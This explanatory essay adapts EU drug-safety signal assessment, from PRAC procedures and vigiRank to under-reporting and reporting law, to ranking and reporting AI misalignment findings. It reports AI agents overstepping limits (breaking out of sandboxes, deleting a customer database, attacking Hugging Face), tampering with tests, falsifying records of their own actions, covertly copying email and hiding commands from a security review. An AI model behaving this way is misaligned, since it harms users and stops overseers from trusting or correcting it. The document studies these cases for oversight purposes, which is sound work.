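Some problems need attention sooner than the PRAC's usual timetable allows. A problem is an "emerging safety issue" if a company believes it needs urgent attention because its impact could be major and regulators may have to act promptly. Examples are an unexpected rise in deaths during a trial, published cases that might lead to a drug's withdrawal, and a non-EU regulator's decision to suspend the drug.

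The company must notify regulators in writing as soon as possible, and no later than three working days after it establishes that the problem meets the definition. Because the three days run from the company's own judgement, a company that is slow to reach it can still meet the limit. The notice describes the problem, the sources of information, and any action the company has taken or plans to take. It does not replace the ordinary case report. Regulators then assess the urgency and agree on the next steps. They also have their own rapid alert system for signals that need action before the PRAC's next meeting.

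The European Medicines Agency warns companies not to overload the channel for urgent reports with less urgent information. If the maker of the migraine tablet sent in every report of pancreatitis as an emergency, the agency's staff would have less time for real emergencies.

Regulators can also take protective measures before the full assessment, as Austria did with one batch of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and lift them later if the evidence turns out to be weak.

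### Scoring the evidence with vigiRank

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of case reports, contains far more pairs of drug and reaction than anyone can read about. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, describe the tool that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses to decide which pairs its staff should read first. The score depends on five inputs:

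- whether the pair shows disproportionality;
- how many reports are well documented, with a completeness score of at least 0.9 out of 1;
- how many reports arrived in the last three years;
- how many include a written account of the case;
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected.

The tool converts each input into a number, multiplies it by a weight estimated from earlier data, and adds the results to a constant. In the team's fictional example, a pair has eight reports. Three are well documented, three are recent and three include a written account. Four countries have more reports than expected, and the pair shows disproportionality. The total is −1.45, which a standard formula converts into a probability:

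score = 1 / (1 + e^1.45) ≈ 0.19

Scores can range from 0.011 to 0.34. A pair with disproportionality and none of the other features scores only 0.023.

The centre tested vigiRank in May 2014 on new drugs and critical reactions, using pairs with at most 30 reports from at least two countries. Staff read about 194 pairs, starting with the highest scores. Experts examined 18 in depth, and 6 became signals, or 3.1% of the pairs read. From 2009 to 2013, when the centre had screened similar pairs for disproportionality alone, 1,592 initial assessments led to 215 in-depth ones and 19 signals (1.2%).

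The difference is statistically significant, but six is a small number of signals, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.1% runs from about 1% to 7%. The centre had also changed its staff and working methods between the two periods. Staff read the vigiRank list from the top, whereas before they had read any pair that newly crossed the threshold, so part of the gain may come from reading the best pairs first. The researchers work at the centre that developed the tool, and a pair counted as a signal when the centre decided to circulate a warning, whether or not later research supported the warning. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs independent verification.

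The vigiRank score measures only the strength of the evidence. The centre accounted for severity beforehand by limiting the list to critical reactions. Some other tools add points for evidence and severity into one score. *Real-world safety profile and mechanistic insights into regorafenib-induced liver failure*, a study of a cancer drug, gives each reaction up to 2 points on each of four criteria: how often it appears in reports, how many statistical methods flag it, what share of the reports describe a death, and whether it is on the European Medicines Agency's lists of important events.

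A total of 3 to 5 points means moderate priority. A harmless reaction with strong statistical support can score 4 (2 + 2 + 0 + 0), and so can a usually fatal reaction that only one method flags (0 + 0 + 2 + 2). Both get the same priority, although the first may need only a line in the leaflet and the second needs an urgent investigation.

### What predicted a change to the product information

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined which signals led the PRAC to act. The committee assessed 300 signals between September 2012 and May 2016. The researchers excluded 128, mostly because the PRAC had moved them to another procedure. Of the remaining 172 signals, 101 led to a change in the product information, and the committee closed the other 71 without action.

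| Characteristic | Changes among signals with it | Changes among signals without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from at least three types of source | 18 of 20 (90%) | 83 of 152 (55%) | 7.8 (1.5 to 40.1) |
| Serious event | 95 of 155 (61%) | 6 of 17 (35%) | 4.2 (1.3 to 13.9) |
| Plausible mechanism | 74 of 102 (73%) | 27 of 70 (39%) | 3.9 (1.9 to 8.0) |
| Drug no more than five years old | 16 of 21 (76%) | 85 of 151 (56%) | 3.9 (1.2 to 12.7) |
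| Positive rechallenge | 34 of 52 (65%) | 67 of 120 (56%) | Not in the final model |
| Disproportionality | 40 of 71 (56%) | 61 of 101 (60%) | Not in the final model |

An adjusted odds ratio of 3.9 means that the odds of a change were 3.9 times as high for signals with the characteristic as for those without it, after adjusting for the other characteristics in the model. The intervals are wide because some groups were small. Only two of the 20 signals with three or more types of source ended without a change, and only 17 signals concerned events that were not serious.

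Disproportionality may still be useful for detection despite its weak result. A signal without a statistical flag probably reached the committee because something else about it was convincing, so the flag could no longer separate good signals from bad ones.

A plausible mechanism is a less reliable predictor than its odds ratio suggests. The researchers counted a mechanism as plausible if the assessment discussed even a hypothetical one, and hypothetical mechanisms are easy to find. The lack of a plausible mechanism can also count against a signal. The committee rejected a suspected link between brain tumours and two arthritis drugs, adalimumab and infliximab, partly because the drugs' molecules are probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain.

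The study predicts the PRAC's decisions, which may differ from what the drugs caused. It also left out 20 signals that led to other regulatory actions, so it cannot show what predicts those actions.

The study also compared 13 signals that led only to a new warning with 40 that led only to a new entry in the list of side effects. The signals that led to warnings were more likely to concern serious events, while those that led to side-effect entries were more likely to have a positive rechallenge or at least three types of source. The groups are small and the study used a lenient test of significance, but the pattern suggests that the committee may warn doctors about a serious possibility before it has enough evidence to list the event as a side effect.

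### What carries over to AI models

Most of the EU criteria have a counterpart for AI models. The mapping below is an illustration.

| Drug criterion | Counterpart for a model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The harm that occurred, and the harm that would have followed if a safeguard had failed | Outcome alone misses failed attempts |
| Reversibility | Whether the people affected can restore what they lost | A backup restores files, but nobody can recall leaked data |
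| Exposure | Sessions in which the model has the relevant tools | The developer can often count them |
| Vulnerable groups | Children, people in crisis, and organisations that don't check the model's work | The developer may not know who the user is |
| Effects of stopping | What users lose if the developer disables the model or one of its tools | Often small, because another model can take over |
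| Class-wide reach | Other models with similar training | Outsiders rarely know enough about the training to judge |

The seriousness criterion needs the largest change. An OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, and it harmed nobody. A scale based on outcomes would rank this below an agent mistakenly deleting a customer's holiday photos. A model that tries to hide its actions and fails also causes no damage, but it might succeed against a weaker monitor.

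An assessor can give each incident two grades, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that would have followed if the safeguard had failed. The second grade needs a limit, because people can imagine almost any misconduct leading to catastrophe. A reasonable limit is what the model could have done with the tools and permissions it had in that session. An agent that could read only one mailbox might have leaked that mailbox, but not the whole company's records.

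Novelty is easier to check than seriousness. Many models come with a system card, in which the developer describes its tests and the faults it knows about. The card serves much the same purpose as a medicine's product information. If it already describes a behaviour, a further report adds little unless the behaviour has become more frequent, more harmful or harder to detect. The assessor should compare the rates and circumstances in the report with those in the card, since the card may describe a fault that appeared only in artificial tests.

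A known behaviour should rise in rank if it returns after the developer claimed to have fixed it. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that new training stopped a model from tampering with tests, based on 300 clean replays. That result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, so a few reports of tampering by a popular model would not contradict the claim. But if an investigator replays one of the reported incidents and the model tampers with the test in 10 of 50 runs, the fix has failed in that setting.

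That result is more worrying than the original fault because the safety case probably relies on the fix, and because the training may have taught the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the developer's tests. A ranking system that scores known behaviours low by default would put this finding near the bottom.

Product age is less useful for ranking signals about models than about drugs. Insani and colleagues found more changes for drugs up to five years old, but developers replace models so quickly that nearly all of them would count as new. The number of days since the last update would be more useful to an assessor.

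A developer could also build something like vigiRank. It would count separate tools and customers instead of countries, which would help show whether 40 reports came from 40 settings or four. It would use complete logs in place of well-documented case reports. But developers lack the past cases needed to set the weights, as they do for the adapted Naranjo questions.

### METR's axes and the Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels

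METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR rates each case on two axes, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers what the agent did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user, discouraging an investigation or erasing evidence.

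The overreach and deception axes each have four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks each incident within its tier. For overreach, it considers how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and for deception, how hard it would have been to reliably discover the act.

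This approach accounts for harmless precursors, because failed concealment can still receive a high deception score. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incidents in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, but in its later review of the Hugging Face attack, it found agents that had falsified records of their own actions.

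The axes leave out what was at stake. An agent that exceeds its permissions to delete a test file could receive the same overreach score as one that exceeds them to delete a hospital's records. The catalogue is also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations because they were interesting, and left out many of the more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more details than its competitors. Seven of those 21 involve Claude Opus 4.7, the model that did the grading.

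The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, offers a scale for the overall situation. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, start with seven indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation;
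- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after deployment.

They then define six warning levels, modelled partly on the British terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, tests or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
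| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different deployments, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale |

A minister can use such levels to judge how worried to be, but they are hard to use for ranking findings. A harmless case of expert concealment and a harmful but clumsy failure could both contribute to Level 4. The definition of Level 4 also lists several conditions without making clear whether all must hold. The incidents in *Scheming in the wild* would probably satisfy Level 3. Whether the world has since reached Level 4 depends on how an assessor reads that list, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues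 decline to say which level currently applies.

Some of their evidence may reflect a lack of skill rather than misalignment. For example, they count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found security weaknesses in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files.

The two schemes could be used together, since METR grades incidents and the institute grades the situation those incidents add up to. An assessor choosing between two findings would still have to add likely harm to METR's axes and judge the quality of the evidence separately.

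### Three findings to rank

Suppose a developer has three findings about the same model and one team to investigate them.

A coding agent deleted a customer's database despite instructions to keep all data. The developer replayed the incident 50 times, and the agent deleted the data in 3 of the runs (6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%). The customer restored most of the data from a backup.

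The developer has received 300 reports that the model praises users' ideas too much. The system card describes this fault, and the number of reports per million sessions has not changed.

**Possible concealment.** In one customer's log, an agent appears to have stopped recording its commands four minutes before an automatic security review and started again afterwards. The customer thinks the recording software crashed. The system has changed since then, so nobody can replay the incident exactly.

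| | Deleted data | Flattery | Possible concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model did it | High | High | Low |
| Confidence that it was misalignment | Moderate, since the agent may have confused two databases | Moderate | Low |
| Harm so far | Serious for one customer | Usually minor | None known |
| Harm if it recurs unchecked | Serious, but backups limit it | Serious for a few vulnerable users | Potentially very high, because it could hide other misconduct |
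| Novelty | New | Already disclosed | New |

A score based only on evidence would probably rank flattery first, because it has the most reports. The EU criteria would rank the deleted data first, because that finding is new, harmful and at least partly reproducible. Flattery would remain under routine monitoring. An assessor might well decline to validate the concealment signal, which is a single case with a credible innocent explanation.

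A precautionary rule gives priority to the worst harm that is reasonably possible, even if the evidence is weak, so possible concealment comes first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue similarly that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. But their 5% is the probability of a disaster. A 5% chance that one log shows concealment implies a far smaller chance of disaster, because many other things would also have to go wrong.

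The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the deletion was misalignment and a 5% chance that the gap in the log was. If priority is probability multiplied by harm, concealment comes first only if it would be at least this many times as harmful:

0.60 / 0.05 = 12

If the chance of concealment is 1%, the harm would have to be 60 times as great. An assessor can't measure this ratio, but colleagues can discuss it more easily than a single score because they can see whether they disagree about the evidence or the harm.

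Drug regulators can often wait after a weak first report, because a real reaction will usually produce more cases. Successful concealment, however, reduces the number of later reports, an effect the calculation leaves out. Six months without a similar log is therefore less reassuring than six months without another case of pancreatitis. This is the best argument for ranking the concealment log above better-documented findings.

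The precautionary rule also has a serious drawback: anyone could reach the top of the list with a forged log and a frightening accusation, and the team might never get to the deleted data. The European Medicines Agency's warning about saturating its urgent channel applies here. The developer could apply the rule only to reports that meet a minimum standard, such as having a log it can authenticate and a known model version.

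The developer can avoid much of the conflict by ranking investigations separately from restrictions. It can start requiring human approval for deletions the same day, because the harm is well documented and the measure inconveniences users little. It has no good reason yet to restrict the model over the concealment log, but it should investigate quickly, before anyone deletes the records. Staff can save the log, look for signs of a crash and search other sessions for similar gaps. They should not close the case just because the customer blames the software. The European Medicines Agency's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) likewise bars companies from rejecting a case only because the person who reported it thought the drug was not responsible.

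Flattery ranks last under this arrangement, but some of the 300 reports may be more serious than the rest. If four of them describe the model encouraging a person in a mental health crisis to stop treatment, those four belong in a separate group, much as analysts detected myocarditis in young men only when they separated young men from everyone else.

### From a ranking to a change in the safety case

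The European Medicines Agency now groups most PRAC recommendations under three headings: no further action, a request for more information, and regulatory action. Each has a rough equivalent in a model's safety case. The matches below are illustrative.

| PRAC recommendation | Change to the safety case | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring only | None, but the developer records the finding and its reasons | Flattery at the disclosed rate |
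| More data from the company, either now or in a periodic report | Mark the affected claim as under review, with a deadline | The concealment log |
| A new safety study | Add a test or monitoring period on which the claim depends | A search for unexplained gaps in other logs |
| A change to the product information | Narrow the claim and correct the system card | A measured failure rate replaces "keeps data when told to" |
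| A letter to health professionals or educational material | Warn customers and include their precautions in the argument | Advice to keep backups |
| An inspection | Ask outsiders to check the evidence behind the case | Doubts about whether the logs are complete |
| A formal EU-level review, which may lead to restriction, suspension or withdrawal | Restrict the stated use, or withdraw the safety case and the model | Repeated, confirmed concealment |

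Several of these can apply at once. For the deleted data, the developer might require human approval for deletions, warn customers and correct the system card on the same day, then run more replays to find out what triggers the behaviour.

The match is weakest when the evidence is inconclusive. According to the European Medicines Agency, an evaluation can refute a signal, make it an identified risk that the medicine causes, or leave it as a potential risk, where there is reason to suspect the medicine but too little evidence to conclude that it is the cause. A medicine with a potential risk normally stays on the market while companies collect more data.

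A safety case has a different burden of proof, because the developer has to show that the system is safe enough. Suppose the case relies on the claim that the model never hides its commands from reviewers. One suspicious log doesn't disprove that claim, but the developer can no longer present it as well supported. How much this weakens the case depends on what else supports it. If a second recorder that the model cannot reach also stores every command, the conclusion may still hold even if the claim is false. If the developer has no such recorder, installing one may be quicker than finding out what happened in those four minutes.

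The developer must also decide how long to keep an unresolved finding open. If a second evaluation of a drug signal is inconclusive, the European Medicines Agency decides case by case whether to continue, considering the signal's medical importance, how many people take the drug, the likely effect on the drug's balance of benefit and risk, and the weight of the evidence. The potential harm and the model's wide use are reasons to keep investigating the concealment log, but the evidence is weak, which is a reason to close the finding. If the developer finds no similar gaps and no sign of concealment in several hundred replays of a reconstructed session, it could reasonably close the finding as unresolved and keep the log in case a second one appears.

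## Who reports, who judges and what goes unreported

A developer or regulator can only rank the findings that reach it. Most drug reactions never reach a regulator, even though companies must by law pass on the reports they receive. AI developers have much narrower reporting duties.

### How much the drug system misses

Researchers measure under-reporting by searching intensively for adverse drug reactions in a hospital or general practice, then checking what share of them nobody reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median unreported share was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

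That range makes it hard to work back from reports to patients. Suppose a database holds 12 reports of a reaction:

estimated cases = reports / (1 − share unreported) = 12 / 0.06 = 200

With 82% unreported the answer is 67, and with 98% it is 600.

Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%. The review is twenty years old and called for research into whether online and patient reporting would help, so the current figures may be lower.

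Doctors fail to report adverse reactions because they forget, lack time, don't know how to use the system or are unsure that the drug was responsible, according to research cited in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). Uncertainty is a poor reason not to report, because a report requires only a suspicion. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) also points to an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

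### From first report to withdrawal

Onakpoya and his co-authors also measured how long harmful medicines stayed on sale. They studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. The intervals in the table are medians, so they need not add up.

| Interval | All medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
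| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals. For 330 of the medicines (71%), the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports or similar studies. That share fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contained only 26 medicines.

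Some of the delay was unavoidable. The researchers found each first report with hindsight, and a regulator who withdrew every drug after one report would remove many safe ones. The shorter intervals for newer medicines are partly an artefact. A drug that reached the market in 2000 and stayed there until 2020 would not appear in the data, so the newer group contains only the quicker withdrawals.

Regulators usually discuss a problem long before they take the most drastic step, withdrawing the drug, but even that first discussion can come late. *Impact of literature reports on drug safety signals* examined 73 drug-event pairs. The longest gap between the first published case entering the EU database and the PRAC's first discussion was 13 years.

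### Why rare reactions stand out and heart attacks do not

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction, usually caused by a medicine, in which the skin blisters and comes away in sheets. Doctors are unlikely to overlook it, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes over six years, or about 27, were reported to the national monitoring programme. Still, the illness is so rare without a drug that three or four reports naming the same new medicine would attract attention.

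In an invented example, a million people take a drug for a year, and it causes 50 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis and 1,000 heart attacks. Without the drug, the same people would have had 2 cases of the skin reaction and 5,000 heart attacks.

skin reaction: 52 / 2 = 26

heart attacks: 6,000 / 5,000 = 1.2

The drug causes twenty times as many heart attacks as skin reactions, but even if doctors reported every case, the heart attack count would rise by only a fifth. In practice, they would seldom suspect the drug.

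Something similar happened with rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that went on sale in 1999. A trial submitted to the US regulator in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The difference was at first attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo found the same danger.

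Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what two kinds of database would have shown about rofecoxib at the time. European health records covering about 30 million people gave a relative risk of 4.5 for heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000. The World Health Organization's database of case reports crossed its threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. It eventually held 2,422 reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the warnings.

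The four-year gap may be an overestimate. The search terms Patadia and colleagues list for the case reports do not include plain "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed earlier reports. Their method for health records did not correct for other differences between patients. Getting access to such records can also take six months to a year.

A study with better controls also found an early warning, though slightly later. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, used British general practice records of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the illness with the same patient's use in earlier months, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people. The risk was detectable two years after launch,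 with a ratio of 3.94 (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 8.25). When they compared patients with other rofecoxib users, detection took three years.

Both teams knew which drug and illness to examine. A regulator in 2001 would have had to pick this pair out of thousands, unless the 2000 trial had prompted a search.

Public reporting of misalignment probably has the same blind spot. An agent that publishes an attack on a volunteer is as conspicuous as a rare skin disease, and somebody will post about it. A model that slightly favoured its developer's products whenever it gave business advice would produce thousands of ordinary-looking answers. No user could detect the bias from one conversation, so public reports would be nearly useless, and the developer would have to look for the bias in experiments or large samples of logs.

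### Companies search, regulators decide

EU law gives both companies and regulators the task of looking for safety signals. A company must use all the data it has to monitor its own products. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how companies, regulators and trial sponsors share case reports through the EudraVigilance database. Regulators also review this database themselves. A company can supply further data during an assessment, but it does not decide the outcome.

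This separation matters because the company usually knows the most about the medicine and has the most to lose from a warning. Regulators can use its knowledge without having to accept its conclusion. They can also read the underlying case reports, so a company cannot easily hide a signal from them by dismissing it.

In August 2025, companies stopped having to send regulators a standalone notification each time they validated a signal. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains what they must do instead. The earlier pilot, which began in February 2018, covered a limited list of active substances, whereas the duty to monitor EudraVigilance now applies to every company with a medicine authorised in the European Economic Area. Companies must still:

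- check EudraVigilance alongside their other sources, as often as the medicine's risks and characteristics require;
- describe in their written procedures how they use the data;
- apply to change the product information when the evidence calls for it;
- present their evaluation of signals in periodic safety reports, if they have to submit such reports;
- include relevant EudraVigilance data when the PRAC asks for a review.

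The agency also expects companies to use the database when they validate and evaluate signals, including signals they found elsewhere. The three-day channel for urgent problems is separate from the notifications that ended.

With this change, regulators might not learn of a signal that a company validates from its own unpublished data until the next periodic report. They still receive the case reports and screen them independently, so they probably lose little when the signal comes from the EudraVigilance database. No AI regulator has a comparable database, so a rule that let AI developers keep their validated signals to themselves would leave outsiders with almost no information.

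### AI reporting law at the end of 2026

Some AI developers now have a legal duty to report incidents. The table summarises three laws and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Reportable events | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
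| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | Article 55 has applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
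| New York, RAISE Act | The same events as in California | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

High-risk systems are those companies use for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amending law had delayed the main rules for them. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the New York starting date.

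These rules do not cover most misalignment findings that involve no harm. Article 73 applies only after harm has occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so a developer need not report an agent that wrote scripts to copy email but never ran them. Under the Code, a developer must report a harmless finding only if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

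California's SB 53 goes furthest, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required harm on a similar scale, but the final version adopts SB 53's definition, including the clause on deception.

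The clause covers little of the conduct in the cases discussed above. The model that rewrote a failing test misled a customer, not its developer. The agent that may have stopped recording its commands evaded a customer's security review, and the log does not show a catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting the clause, since some falsified records of their own actions during an OpenAI evaluation that was not designed to elicit deception. The developer is the first to judge whether that conduct materially increased catastrophic risk.

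Drug companies have a lower reporting threshold than AI developers. They must report a serious, unexpected reaction within 15 days if someone suspects the drug caused it. SB 53 also gives developers 15 days, but requires a report only when there has been harm or a demonstrated increase in an extreme risk. A regulator that receives only reports meeting SB 53's threshold cannot do much signal detection, because it doesn't see the weak early cases.

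Other jurisdictions do not fill this gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that China and South Korea were the only other places with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. The Chinese rules require companies to report illegal content, which is different from misalignment.

### What researchers say is missing

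The legal definitions differ from those researchers use. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although high-risk industries routinely study them. Without such a system, the email scripts might be recorded in one database but not another, and create no legal duty anywhere.

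Report forms also differ in what they cover. The European Commission's draft template has open questions about what went wrong and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD asks at the outset whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and also asks about misuse and human error. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants technical documents such as system cards. The Commission's "end date" could mean either the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

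Sidhu and colleagues propose a common form that reporters complete in stages. An initial report would need only the system, the setting, the type and approximate size of the harm, and the suspected cause. Later reports would carry the same identification number. Reporters would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, so readers could tell missing information from a negative finding. The engineer whose model rewrote a test could complete such a form in minutes and mark the cause as "unknown".

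A report form can't replace the logs, which may be split among cloud providers, businesses and developers. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, and files its initial report on day 15, an authority has about two weeks to ask for them. Keeping all logs for years would create a privacy risk, since researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company removes their names.

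Companies also differ in how well they collect reports. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. Only two described a way to trace a model's outputs after other companies had used them. Published policies may omit internal practices, so the true numbers may be higher. Automated monitoring cannot replace people, who reported 38.3% of production incidents in one study of generative AI cloud services. Those incidents include far more than misalignment.

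Comparing incidents across companies requires shared categories as well as shared data. The AI Incident Database offers several classification systems, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Having several systems can be useful, because one may classify causes and another harms, but an analyst needs at least one that covers every case.

Public corporate disclosures are a poor alternative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the financial filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator. In their filings, the companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents, and half involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before or after the incident. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news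 media.

The 2% figure is not comparable with the 6% of drug reactions that people report, because financial filings exist to inform investors and most incidents do not affect a company's value. All the matched incidents were also already public. The study does show that outsiders cannot rely on these filings to learn about harm. Allmendinger and colleagues add that serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act will go to authorities, not the public, so independent researchers may not be able to analyse those either.

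### The case for an independent assessor

A developer that investigates its own model has a stake in what it finds. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its first, milder judgement of its models' attacks on real systems. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but outsiders had to wait for the company to reconsider. An outside assessor with records from several developers could notice a fault that their models share, even if each company has only two or three cases.

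Wei and Heim looked for precedents in nine American industries. In aviation, the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, so people have less reason to hide their mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is not a regulator either, and it lets outside experts take part.

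Wei and Heim conclude that one system can rarely be used for both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine will not report voluntarily. An AI assessor modelled on NASA could collect near misses while a regulator handled mandatory reports of harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend a compatible division, with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. They warn that broad or vague reporting duties could flood the system with poor data.

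The PRAC is a partial counterexample because the same committee learns from reports and recommends restrictions. But its reports come from many doctors and patients as well as from the companies it may restrict. In AI, the developer often holds the only complete record, so its willingness to cooperate matters more.

Developers can object to disclosure because logs contain users' private messages and commercial secrets, and because a detailed account of an attack may help someone repeat it. Wei and Heim accept that sharing security weaknesses is risky, but consider information about safety hazards critical to learning. An assessor could see the full record and publish only part of it, which is roughly how OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators worked. But a company should not have an unrestricted veto over disclosure, because Gailmard and colleagues report that firms use trade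 secrecy to withhold information that regulators may need.

The objection that public assessors lack expertise is stronger. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An assessor with so little money would struggle to hire people who can reconstruct an incident or rerun a large model. But drug companies also know their products better than regulators do, and regulators manage by demanding data and questioning the company's analysis. A public body can also run its own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it found GPT-6 Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had requested.

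A developer can restrict a dangerous tool on the first day and let the assessor examine the cause afterwards. Waiting for the assessor would be a problem because a drug signal takes about five months from validation to the end of assessment, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model. The number of incidents is harder to deal with than the delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026, so an assessor would have to choose a small number and spot-check how the developers had handled the rest.

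Outside assessors also need legal protection and sources inside the companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which would shield good-faith evaluators from legal action, and protection for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a developer closed a misalignment report too quickly may be the only person who can tell an assessor which log to request.
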